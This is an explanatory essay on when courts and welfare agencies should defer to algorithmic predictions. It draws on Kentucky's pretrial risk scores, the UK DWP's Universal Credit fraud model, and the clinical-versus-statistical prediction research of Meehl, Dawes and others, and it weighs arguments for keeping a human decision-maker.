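# When Humans Should Defer to Machine Judgment in High-Stakes Public Decisions

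## What it means to defer to a machine

Courts, welfare agencies and other public bodies make many decisions that depend on a forecast, such as whether a defendant will come back for trial or whether a claim will prove honest. They use machines for some of these decisions. A machine here means any procedure, from a checklist with points to an AI model, that turns recorded data into a prediction, a recommendation or a decision without human judgment in the individual case. An official defers to a machine by letting its output decide a case, even if the official would have judged otherwise. Scholars have argued since the 1950s about when officials should defer. In that decade, the psychologist Paul Meehl found that simple formulas usually predicted at least as well as trained experts.

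A bail hearing is one example. Police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White in August 2018 on two drug charges, a gun charge and two traffic violations. Judge Megan Thornton set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent the next 83 days in jail before trial (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a judge now receives the police citation, the criminal history, and a report with the risk scores and a recommendation (Darcy, 2026, *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*), and then makes the decision.

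The other example comes from Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, whose claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs these requests through a model that estimates the probability of fraud, and an official approves or declines the high-risk ones. Under the safeguards in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official sees no risk rating and does not know that the model referred the request. The flag leads to a check before payment and is not an accusation. The department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, according to its written answer of October 2026 in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

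A person currently has the last word on both White's liberty and a claimant's advance, but one system leaves more of the decision to the machine than the other does.

### How much the official hands over

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) places public systems on a spectrum: no algorithm, predictions only, predictions with recommendations, and rules that dictate the outcome. It helps to divide the last category further, because these rules differ in what a person can do afterwards.

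The weakest form of deference is to use a machine's output only as information. Until June 2011, Kentucky's judges were told whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk, but were given no advice on what to do about it. McKay reports that about 90 percent of cases that spring were rated low or moderate risk, yet judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of those.

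Some machines go further and recommend a decision, although a person still makes it. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but the scoring method stayed the same. Albright found that lenient decisions in those groups rose by 50 percent. The new law also required judges to consider the scores, which some had ignored, so Albright separated the two effects and estimated the recommendation's own contribution at 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow an official recommendation take less of the blame if the defendant then offends.

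Under a stronger arrangement, the machine decides unless a person objects. Kentucky's pre-arraignment release comes close to this. Staff release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants on certain minor charges without calling a judge, and the courts' database can log the decision under "judge code 000001" (Christopher, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2025, *Pretrial Release Decisions and Outcomes*). If staff release someone who was not eligible, they notify a judge, who may issue an arrest warrant. This lets judges correct mistakes in applying the rule, but they have no say at this stage if they merely disagree with the rule itself.

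Deference can also mean letting the machine decide and having a person hear appeals. UK law now permits this by default for many decisions that have no "meaningful human involvement", according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025). The people affected must be able to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This means the person harmed by an error, rather than an official, has to spot it.

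At the far end, the machine decides alone. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a spam filter. Public bodies rarely deliberately refuse requests this way, but they may approve them this way. DWP's safeguards rule out automated decisions by the model. That is true of refusals, but DWP automatically approves requests that no fraud control picks out, and typically pays them the same day. Claimants who have been paid have no reason to appeal, so the department sends officials a random sample of low-risk requests to find out what the model misses.

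The formal arrangement does not determine how much influence the machine has. An official with the last word may lack the time, context or skills to use it, and may approve whatever the machine proposes. Officials also sometimes disregard the machine's advice. American Constitution Society (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and found that risk tools recommended less jail for many defendants but hardly changed incarceration rates, with wide variation between judges. This is compatible with Albright's result on money bail, since a 50 percent rise in the share of lower-risk defendants spared money bail, from a base of 32 percent, would still leave about half of them facing it. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that DWP, which was testing an AI model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, gave an assurance in November 2026 that staff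 would make all the decisions. That assurance leaves open how closely staff will follow the model.

### Rules, scores and general-purpose models

A fixed-rule system applies written conditions and need not predict anything. Examples include Kentucky's list of charges that rule out automatic release and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year.

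A statistical score is a weighted sum of recorded facts. Kentucky's 2011 scale had twelve questions and a maximum of 24 points. A defendant would score 13, the top of the moderate band, if they had no verified local address of at least a year's standing (2 points), were charged while another case was pending (7), and had earlier misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug abuse (2). Having no verified means of support would add one point and move the same defendant into the "high risk" category. After June 2011, the judge would receive a recommendation of release without money bail if this defendant scored 13, but not 14.

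Most tools now in use in criminal justice are of this simple kind. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on them and finds only one clear case of advanced machine learning in crime prediction, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American pretrial tool, uses nine factors with whole-number weights. DWP's model does use machine learning. Developers gave it past requests and their outcomes, and it derived its own weights for the features associated with fraud. Even so, it has one task and one target, the recorded outcome its builders chose for it to predict.

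Unlike simple scores, general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are not built to predict a single outcome. They can use police reports or clinical notes that a points scale cannot, but their error rate on the official's task is unknown, and their answers may change with the wording of the request. Findings about simple scores therefore do not necessarily apply to them.

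### From a prediction to a decision

A prediction gives the likelihood of an event, such as a 35 percent chance that a defendant will commit an offence before trial. Deciding whether to jail the defendant also requires someone to judge how bad each possible mistake would be and set a cut-off accordingly. Albright calls a recommendation a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", and many mappings can fit the same predictions.

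Suppose a judge thinks releasing someone who then offends is four times as bad as jailing someone who would not have offended. If *p* is the probability of an offence, the expected harm is 4*p* from release and 1 − *p* from jail, so jail does less expected harm when *p* is above 20 percent. A judge who minds both mistakes equally should use a cut-off of 50 percent, and one who thinks needless jail is four times as bad should use 80 percent. All three can accept that a defendant has a 35 percent chance of offending, but only the first would jail the defendant. More data would not settle their disagreement, because they differ over how bad each mistake is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also treat the choice of threshold as a matter of values, and suggest that some of the difference between strict and lenient judges reflects which error they would rather make.

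The prediction also differs from the decision in two other ways. The predicted outcome may be a poor proxy for what the official cares about. Rearrest, for instance, depends on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. The decision may also serve purposes that have nothing to do with forecasting, such as retribution in sentencing.

### Measuring a machine's errors

A false positive is a person the machine wrongly flags, and a false negative is a person it wrongly clears. In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants, 20 would miss their court date if released and 80 would attend. The table gives invented results for one tool at two cut-offs and for a rule that flags nobody.

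| Cut-off | Flagged | False positives | False negatives | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 16 | 6 | 78 |
| Low | 50 | 32 | 2 | 66 |
| Nobody flagged | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Lowering the cut-off catches four more of the people who would miss court but adds 16 false alarms. The last row shows that accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, can be misleading. Flagging nobody scores highest on accuracy because most people attend, but it catches none of the people who would miss court.

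In real bail cases, officials can see the error when a released defendant fails to appear, but not when a judge jails someone who would have appeared. McKay notes that this imbalance may push decision-makers towards harshness.

A tool is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its scores predict. If 200 people each receive a score of 10 percent and about 20 of them miss court, the tool is well calibrated at that level. If 50 do, it understates the risk. Calibration alone does not make a tool useful. If 20 of 100 defendants miss court, a tool that gave all 100 a score of 20 percent would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a judge choose between any two of them.

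The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a tool tells people apart. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who attended. Suppose two defendants who missed court scored 8 and 4, and three who attended scored 6, 3 and 2. The defendant with 8 outranks all three attenders and the one with 4 outranks two of them, so five of the six pairs are ranked correctly and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review of six pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. At 0.70, the tool ranks the wrong person higher in about three pairs out of ten. AUC does not depend on a cut-off, so it cannot help anyone choose one. It also doesn't show whether people given a 10 percent risk miss court about 10 percent of the time.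 Few validation studies report this property, called calibration.

Official figures often omit how often a model's flags are correct. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at finding fraudulent requests. That could mean its flags are correct 29 percent of the time against 10 percent for random checks, or 2.9 percent against 1 percent. Most flagged claimants would be false positives in either case, but in the second nearly all of them would be. "Correct" here also means only that an official refused payment. Errors fall more heavily on older claimants. The model was 2.8 times as likely to flag claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, and its flags on the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. A false positive usually does little harm here, since the median delay for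 a flagged request that an official then approves is one day, whereas a false positive at a bail hearing can keep someone in jail for months.

### Three questions about the evidence

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask separately whether the machine predicts well, whether it predicts better than people, and whether people decide better with it than without it.

In their notation, *Y* is the outcome, such as a missed court date. The machine's prediction, *f*(*X*), uses only recorded facts *X*. The judge's prediction, *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), also depends on private information *U*, which is available to the judge but not the machine, and on noise *ε*, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. To learn whether the machine predicts well, researchers compare *f*(*X*) with *Y*. To learn whether it predicts better than people, they also need the judge's errors. To learn whether it helps, they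 must compare the decisions judges make with and without it.

A machine can predict well and still do worse than a judge, if *U* improves the judge's decisions more than *ε* worsens them. This may be true of the PSA, which was included in the review that found moderate predictive power. In a study discussed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the PSA's recommendations with judges' decisions and found that the PSA misclassified more defendants and produced more false positives. The study covers one tool in one setting, and studies of other tools have favoured the machine.

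A better predictor does not guarantee better decisions either. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, from the same review, people who received an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone, so they would have done better to follow it. One reason, according to *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025), is that information helps only as far as the person can use it correctly, so the most informative facts are not always the most helpful to show.

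The first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, with 1,891 cases, found that giving judges the PSA did not significantly change their error rates, although they followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. The trial is weaker evidence about the effect of a machine that predicts better than judges, because the PSA apparently did not. It does show that a tool with predictive power can leave decisions no better than before. In principle, a machine that predicts worse than judges could still improve their decisions if it made different mistakes and judges knew when to follow it.

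People who accept all of this still disagree about who should decide. Coglianese and Lai (2022) propose in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that public bodies compare human and digital procedures for each use and adopt whichever works better. Others hold that a person must make the final decision even where the algorithm predicts better, because someone has to remain accountable for it. Still others object to using any prediction, whether from a formula or a judge, to decide what happens to a person.

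## The case for following the better predictor

Some scholars hold that officials should normally follow a formula once it has proved the better predictor, because a policy of overruling it will cause more mistakes than it prevents. People lose liberty, money or sometimes their lives when public decisions are mistaken. Meehl and a fellow psychologist, Robyn Dawes, developed this argument for public decisions as well as therapy. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with the Pennsylvania board that considers prisoners for parole after half of their maximum sentence. Daniel Kahneman, whose work with Amos Tversky introduced the idea of cognitive biases, helped explain why experts predict less accurately than formulas. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein, Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai have since applied the argument to government.

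An official can consult both a formula and human judgment, but when the two disagree the official can follow only one, so it matters which is right more often. Professionals often reply that they use both and have no need to choose. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, answer with the case of a dental school applicant. An equation predicts that the applicant will do well, the dean's committee predicts the opposite from the same facts, and the school must still admit or reject the applicant.

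Grove and Meehl also argue on moral grounds that a practitioner who picks the less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the client to satisfy their own feelings. Sunstein argues that if lives are on the line and an algorithm reduces human error, "the moral case for using the algorithm starts to look really strong". In a passage quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, he accepts that people may reasonably prefer to make their own decisions, even less accurate ones, because they enjoy deciding or value the responsibility. A judge cannot use that defence, because the judge's errors can send someone else to jail.

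### What the comparisons found

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of concerned parole. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 people released from three prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as the crime, the sentence, age and earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided, whereas the tally gave a prediction for everyone.

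Other early studies gave the experts more information than the formula. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin asked college counsellors to predict first-year grades. The counsellors had aptitude scores, school records, personality and vocational tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Sarbin's equation used only the aptitude score and the school record. It matched the counsellors for female students and beat them for male students.

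A formula can also use a professional's impressions. Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy had 30 items, some of them highly interpretive judgments about the patient's character. Across the 343 patients for whom Grove and Meehl give results, the scale predicted the correct outcome category, out of five, for about 81 percent, and the psychiatric staff did so for about 45 percent. The staff also judged the outcomes, which probably made their own predictions look more accurate. Psychiatrists made judgments like those in the scale every day, so the scale did better because of how it combined them with the facts.

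Meehl found about 20 such studies when he reviewed the literature in 1954. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one, and a later correction made that one a tie.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, is the largest later review. It is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average, and it substantially outperformed clinical judgment in 33 to 47 percent of studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl had already summarised the data, which came from 617 comparisons in 136 studies. The reviewers left out studies in which the two methods were used on different people or each side had facts that the other lacked. They counted a method as the winner only if its median lead within a study was at least as large as the gap between hit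 rates of 50 and 60 percent. By that standard, the formula won in 64 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and 64 were ties.

The studies covered medical and psychiatric diagnosis, the results of treatment, success in training and employment, parole violation, violence, business failure and football games. The experts included doctors, psychologists, social workers and members of parole boards. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common, although Grove and Meehl had hoped to identify fields that favored clinicians.

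Grove and Meehl count the 64 ties in the formula's favor because a formula usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference in a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The savings are a good reason for an agency to use the formula, but they are not evidence that overruling it harms anyone. In these tied studies, nearly half of the total, following the expert would have lost little accuracy, although a study could count as a tie even if either method was several percentage points more accurate.

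The average advantage is also modest. Sunstein, as quoted by Conversable Economist, reports that formulas are right 73 percent of the time in the median study and clinicians 68 percent. He argues that small gains add up over large populations. With a five-point advantage, an agency that decided 100,000 cases a year would make 5,000 fewer mistakes, but any one person would have only a slightly better chance of a correct prediction.

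Two later meta-analyses looked at narrower fields. One covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners spanning 56 years, and in its most stringent sample, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than the practitioners. The other, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), drew on 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The table gives its average correlations between predictions and later outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

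| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations and often had more information than the formula, but the formula's correlation with job performance was more than 50 percent higher than theirs. Under the most cautious estimate of how the formulas would do with new applicants, their advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse for any. Single studies could still favour human judgment. In a 1964 sample of 38 students, faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with later achievement, against 0.54 for the formula.

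Medical diagnosis gives Meehl's side less support. A review of the limited studies available found that diagnostic rules were rarely superior to clinicians' judgment. The differences between them probably came from using different cut-offs between sick and healthy, so the choice between rules and clinicians depended on how bad each kind of error was, as with cut-offs in bail cases.

### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

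Kuncel and colleagues explain the results with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed. It pictures an expert as looking at a future outcome through a set of recorded facts. Researchers fit two equations to the same facts. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts what the expert will say. They then measure:

- *G*, the correlation between the two equations' predictions, or how well the expert's usual weights match reality
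- *Re*, the correlation between the outcome and the equation that best predicts it, or how predictable the outcome is from these facts
- *Rs*, the correlation between what the expert actually says and the equation that describes the expert, or how consistent the expert is.

The expert's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the expert's predictions and the outcome, is then roughly

accuracy ≈ *G* × *Re* × *Rs*

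Suppose a parole officer's usual weights are nearly right (*G* = 0.9), the outcome is moderately predictable (*Re* = 0.6), and the officer is fairly consistent (*Rs* = 0.7). The officer's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. A formula that applies the officer's own weights the same way every time has an *Rs* of 1, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The best possible weights would raise it only to 0.60. Most of the officer's shortfall therefore comes from inconsistency, not from wrong beliefs about what matters.

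In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who used a personality test to tell psychosis from neurosis. He built an equation to imitate each clinician, and every equation diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinician it imitated. The gain is usually small, but Grove and Meehl report that it has appeared in 15 studies of various tasks.

The short formula leaves out one way in which an expert could recover the loss. The full equation is

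accuracy = *G* × *Re* × *Rs* + *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²)

*C* measures how well the expert's departures from their usual weights match the part of the outcome that the recorded facts fail to predict. Useful private information would raise *C*. For instance, an officer who knows that a prisoner has a job offer from his brother may be right to depart from the usual weights. In the example, *C* would have to be about 0.28 for the officer to match the copied formula. Kuncel and colleagues report that *C* is typically zero or very small, which suggests that most departures are noise.

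*Re* also describes the limits of formulas. Sunstein discusses a contest in which 160 teams used years of detailed data on thousands of American families to predict how the children and their parents would be doing when the child was 15. No team predicted well, and for single events, such as a parent losing a job, the best methods were only slightly better than chance. A formula may still predict such events better than a social worker, but an official would have little reason to be confident in either.

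### Equal weights

Because inconsistency causes most of the error in human judgment, a formula can be useful without having the best weights. Dawes studied what he called improper linear models, whose weights are not chosen to fit the data. In the simplest kind, an expert picks the relevant facts and says whether each raises or lowers the risk. The analyst then puts the facts on a common scale and adds them with equal weights. Burgess's parole tally worked in much the same way.

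Equal weights work because relevant facts tend to be correlated. Suppose two facts, *x* and *y*, are on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.5, and the first should get twice the weight of the second. The correlation between the correct score, 2*x* + *y*, and the equal-weight score, *x* + *y*, is 4.5 / √(7 × 3), or about 0.98. If the correct weights gave an accuracy of 0.60, equal weights would give about 0.59. A mistake about direction is far more serious. If the analyst subtracted the second fact instead of adding it, accuracy would drop to about 0.11.

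Equal weights also have an advantage when data are scarce. Weights estimated from a few dozen cases partly reflect chance features of those cases, so they predict new cases less accurately. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from data. With enough data, though, estimating them is worthwhile, and in the 136 studies weighted equations did better than simple sums of raw scores.

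Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found that even randomly chosen weights did as well as weights copied from experts. Goldberg's equations may therefore have succeeded through consistency alone, not because the clinicians weighted the facts well. Dawes's approach still needs experts who know which facts to collect and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Kuncel and colleagues similarly describe people as effective at gathering information but less effective at combining it.

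### Bias and noise

Experts can also err in a predictable direction when they weigh evidence. In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, Sunstein (2019) argues that judges in bail cases put too much weight on the current charge. He calls this "current offense bias" and compares it to availability bias, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. A violent arrest report may impress a judge more than ten years of kept court dates. In *The use of algorithms in society*, Sunstein also identifies a "mugshot bias" in judges and a "current symptom bias" in doctors deciding whom to test for heart attacks. A formula gives a charge the same weight however shocking the details are.

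Sunstein separates these biases from noise, which is variation in judgments that should be the same. A judge may treat similar defendants differently before and after lunch, and two judges may treat the same defendant differently. In lens-model terms, bias lowers *G* and a single judge's noise lowers *Rs*. Coglianese and Lai point out in The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* that working memory can handle only a few variables at a time, which makes some inconsistency hard to avoid. Noise makes decisions unfair as well as inaccurate. Sunstein argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* that removing it prevents unequal treatment, because a person's fate no longer depends on which official handles the case.

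A formula is just as consistent when it is wrong. Sunstein accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination if their inputs or the outcomes they predict already reflect it. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, reply that an agency may find it easier to correct one shared algorithm than to retrain many officials. That is plausible once someone has found the error. Until then the algorithm repeats it in every case, whereas officials who decide separately may make different mistakes.

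### The broken leg

Meehl recognised one clear exception to following the equation. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the sociologist then learns that Professor X broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Sticking to the equation would be absurd. It leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but in this case the broken leg is decisive. Grove and Meehl also concede that many different facts, each rare, could together affect a sizable group of people.

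They nevertheless think that professionals see broken legs far too often, and they support this with arithmetic. Take Sunstein's median figures of 73 correct predictions out of 100 for the formula and 68 for the expert, and suppose the two disagree about 25 cases. If every prediction is a yes or a no, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. They score the same on the other 75 cases, so the formula's lead of five must come from these 25, with the formula right in 15 and the expert in 10. The expert may vividly remember the 10 successes and still have done more harm than good by overriding the formula. When the two methods are equally accurate overall, the expert's departures from the formula are right about as often as they are wrong.

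The hip cast is a good reason to depart from the formula because anyone can see it and it is almost certain to keep the person at home. If the question is whether a defendant will flee, a stroke that has left the defendant unable to walk is a similar reason. Apparent remorse is different because judges may disagree about whether it is real, and they are unlikely to know how well it predicts attendance at court.

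The arithmetic does not justify a ban on overrides, as Grove and Meehl themselves explain. An expert may disagree with a formula because of inconsistent judgment, without having noticed anything special. Suppose five of the 25 disagreements involve a real broken-leg case, and the expert is right in four of them. The other 20 come from inconsistency, and the expert is right in six. Someone who followed the formula except in the five special cases would be right 76 times out of 100, more often than either the formula or the expert alone.

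Grove and Meehl therefore recommend a high threshold for overruling a formula. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether professionals can keep to such a threshold, though researchers have since examined overrides by judges and other officials.

### Objections to the studies

In the meta-analysis, neither experience nor professional training made much difference to how judges compared with the formula, even though some judges had no experience and others had many years of it. This counts against critics' suspicion that the formulas had beaten weak or inexperienced clinicians. In a 1965 study, Goldberg told judges immediately whether each diagnosis was right, over 861 trials, and they still did much worse than an equation that gave four variables equal weight.

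Some individuals may nevertheless beat a formula. Sunstein cites research on bail in which the best tenth of judges outperform the algorithm, and he suggests that they use private information well. Grove and Meehl would ask how anyone can identify such people in advance. If only one or two clinicians in a hundred do better than the formula, a clinician who claims to be one of them needs a record of past predictions to show it. An agency could keep such records for its officials, and those with good results would have a stronger case for discretion.

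Another objection is that professionals in practice know more than the clinicians in the studies did. In most of the studies, however, the clinician had all the information the formula used and more, and in none did the formula have more, which makes the formula's wins more impressive. The test was still somewhat artificial. The reviewers excluded comparisons in which only the clinicians could decline to predict, since they could then have avoided the hardest cases. Officials can often postpone a decision and call someone for more information, and the studies provide little evidence of how much that helps.

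In court, people most readily object that statistics describe groups, while a judge must decide about an individual. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette, who must choose between a revolver with one live round in its six chambers and another with five. The prisoner will play only once, but the odds still matter. A judge who studies the individual is also relying on probability, because the judge cannot know what the defendant will do.

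Grove and Meehl acknowledge the difficulty that every person belongs to many groups, each with its own rate. In their example, Meehl's own chance of dying within a year starts from the rate for white men aged 75, rises because of his damaged heart valve, and falls because he walks five miles a day and has quit smoking. Each figure is correct for its group. Similarly, two sound risk tools can give one defendant different scores because they use different facts. An official who defers to a score accepts somebody's choice of facts, although an official who relies on intuition makes a similar choice without writing it down.

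None of these replies answers the objection that it is morally wrong to count a person's group membership against them, however accurate the prediction.

### From better predictions to public systems

The studies compare ways of combining facts to predict an outcome that someone can later measure. A public body must also choose the outcome, collect accurate records, set a cut-off, explain its decisions and correct its mistakes. A formula can predict more accurately than the alternatives and still be part of a system that does these things badly. The data also depend on earlier decisions. Burgess, for example, could count successes and failures only among people the board had already released.

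Coglianese and Lai describe human decision-making as a set of algorithms too, some in the brain and others in the procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies. They say these can fail in many ways, from the memory lapses of tired officials to groupthink, the pressure within a group to agree. Decisions on American disability benefits, for instance, differ markedly from one official to another. Coglianese and Lai also cite the Bay of Pigs invasion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, although they do not claim that AI would have prevented either. Examples of human failure cannot establish that a machine would do better, so they ask agencies to test each use of AI.

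*Assessing Automated Administration* sets four preconditions for automation. The agency needs enough money, expertise and computing capacity. It must be able to state its goal with mathematical precision, including how much accuracy it would give up for a fairer distribution of results. It needs enough relevant data. The data must also fit the people the system will affect, and they can stop fitting when circumstances change. An economic forecasting model that worked in stable years might fail in a pandemic. Human judgment may fail then too, so the paper requires only that the machine cope better than the people it would replace.

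If an agency meets these conditions, Coglianese and Lai would have it compare the machine with current practice on task performance, effects on the people who use it or are subject to it, and wider effects on society. Water pollution inspections are a promising use. Research they cite suggests that machine learning could help regulators find up to 600 percent more violators among the facilities they inspect, and a mistaken choice mostly wastes an inspector's visit. Coglianese and Lai would expect much more planning and testing before a machine made high-stakes decisions.

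Their second comparison includes whether people feel the system has served them well, and accuracy may not be enough for that. *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) found that people were about equally divided between preferring a human and preferring an algorithm across a range of settings. Information about the algorithm persuaded a significant number of them to prefer it, but a significant number did not change their minds. A pretrial formula could therefore predict missed court dates better than judges do and still do worse in other respects, for example if defendants could not correct errors in their records.

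## The case for keeping a human decision-maker

Many lawyers and legislators think a machine may advise on a public decision but a person must make it. They can accept Meehl's evidence, because most of their reasons do not depend on people predicting better than formulas. In their view, when the state uses its power to jail someone or stop their income, it owes that person an official who considers their circumstances, uses the discretion the law provides, explains the result and takes responsibility for it.

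An early French rule, adopted in 1978, barred court decisions that assess human behaviour from resting solely on automated processing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining automated decision-making*. A right to a human decision is hard to define, because people already shape a machine's decisions by choosing its data and goal and adjusting it until it works. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right makes sense only as a demand for human judgment after the machine has assessed the particular case. To meet that demand, a person could make every decision with the machine's advice, or the machine could decide and a person could hear appeals. The usual grounds for the right do not all support the same arrangement.

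### Facts the data lack

Aziz Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one caught the error until "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Records contain mistakes and no model includes every fact that could matter, so a machine will always produce some cases like Taylor's.

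Taylor needed a person to check the result, but that person did not have to make the first decision. An official could have checked the machine's refusal before it took effect. An appeal could also have worked, if Taylor had known what was wrong and had been able to wait. Waiting is a serious problem at a bail hearing. If Keith White had won an appeal after a month, he would still have lost that month. The case for a human decision at the start is stronger when the harm is immediate and irreversible.

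Officials can also contribute facts without making the decision. A caseworker could correct a mistaken identity or record a disability, then run the formula again. This would fit the division of labour that Kuncel and colleagues describe, in which people gather information well but combine it less well. Private information justifies a human decision only if officials also use it well, which has to be tested.

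### Discretion

Some laws, which lawyers call rules, tell an official exactly what to check. Others, called standards, use a word such as "reasonable" or "dangerous" and leave the official to work out what matters in each case. Aziz Huq contrasts a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, which is a rule, with an instruction to drive reasonably, which is a standard. If a benefit depends only on age, income and residence, the official has no discretion, so the claimant loses nothing when a machine with accurate records makes the decision.

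A standard may require the official to weigh things that nobody listed in advance. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which people who want machines to replace flawed officials overlook. A statute can also demand individual judgment. Under English homelessness law, a council officer who reviews a homelessness decision must actively and independently reconsider the case, according to Mondaq's *How AI could rewrite homelessness law* (2025). An officer who simply adopted a machine's view would fail in that duty. But the duty applies to the review and does not determine who or what may make the first decision.

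The best argument for having a human make the first decision applies where the law gives officials discretion. Suppose Parliament gives councils an open-ended power to help people in need, and a council lets a formula decide, with appeals to an officer. Parliament intended every applicant to get individual judgment, but only those who appeal will get it, while the rest are judged by a fixed rule that Parliament never passed.

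Aziz Huq replies that officials who apply a standard to thousands of cases tend to develop their own rules, which a machine could follow. But he accepts that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, and that many court decisions have one. He also accepts that a machine needs a fully specified goal, whereas a person can apply a law whose purpose is still developing. A legislature could always replace the standard with a rule, and then the argument from discretion would no longer apply.

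### Someone to answer for the decision

A person who loses a benefit should be able to find out who is responsible. Nobody can discipline a formula or question it in court. But the responsible party need not be the official who handled the case. Samiul Huq's *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) points out that when AI assists an official in the UK, the public authority remains legally responsible. An authority that chose a machine, tested it and let it decide could answer for the results in the same way.

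An official's signature can make responsibility less clear. Albright suggested that Kentucky's judges took less blame when they followed an official recommendation. The official can blame the machine, and its developer can blame the official who signed. Tom Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) cites Ben Green's review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that these policies often rely on checks that people cannot reliably perform, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems.

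A better reason for having a human make the first decision is that it limits how many decisions can be made. An official can consider only so many cases in a day, but a machine can send out thousands of accusations overnight. Aziz Huq makes a similar point about armed drones, where a human role might stop the number of lethal strikes from growing rapidly. A right of appeal would not slow the machine down, because the machine would already have acted. Human decisions delay help as well as harm, so this reason applies more to debts, penalties and accusations than to payments.

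### Reasons and a hearing

Someone who loses liberty or income usually has a claim to an explanation and a chance to reply. The reply is worth little unless the person who hears it can change the outcome. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Under such a right, a machine could still make the first decision, before anyone contests it. If the harm is severe, the hearing would have to come before the decision took effect.

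A simple machine can produce reasons without a person's help. A court could tell a Kentucky defendant that a pending case added seven points to the score, and many judges could not describe their own thinking so exactly. Aziz Huq adds that an ordinary defendant may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. He suggests that a hurried official who ranks people and airs their failings may offend their dignity more than an impersonal machine would. His examples for this, which he calls suggestive, come from therapy chatbots and dating apps, and they are weak evidence about people who are losing their income.

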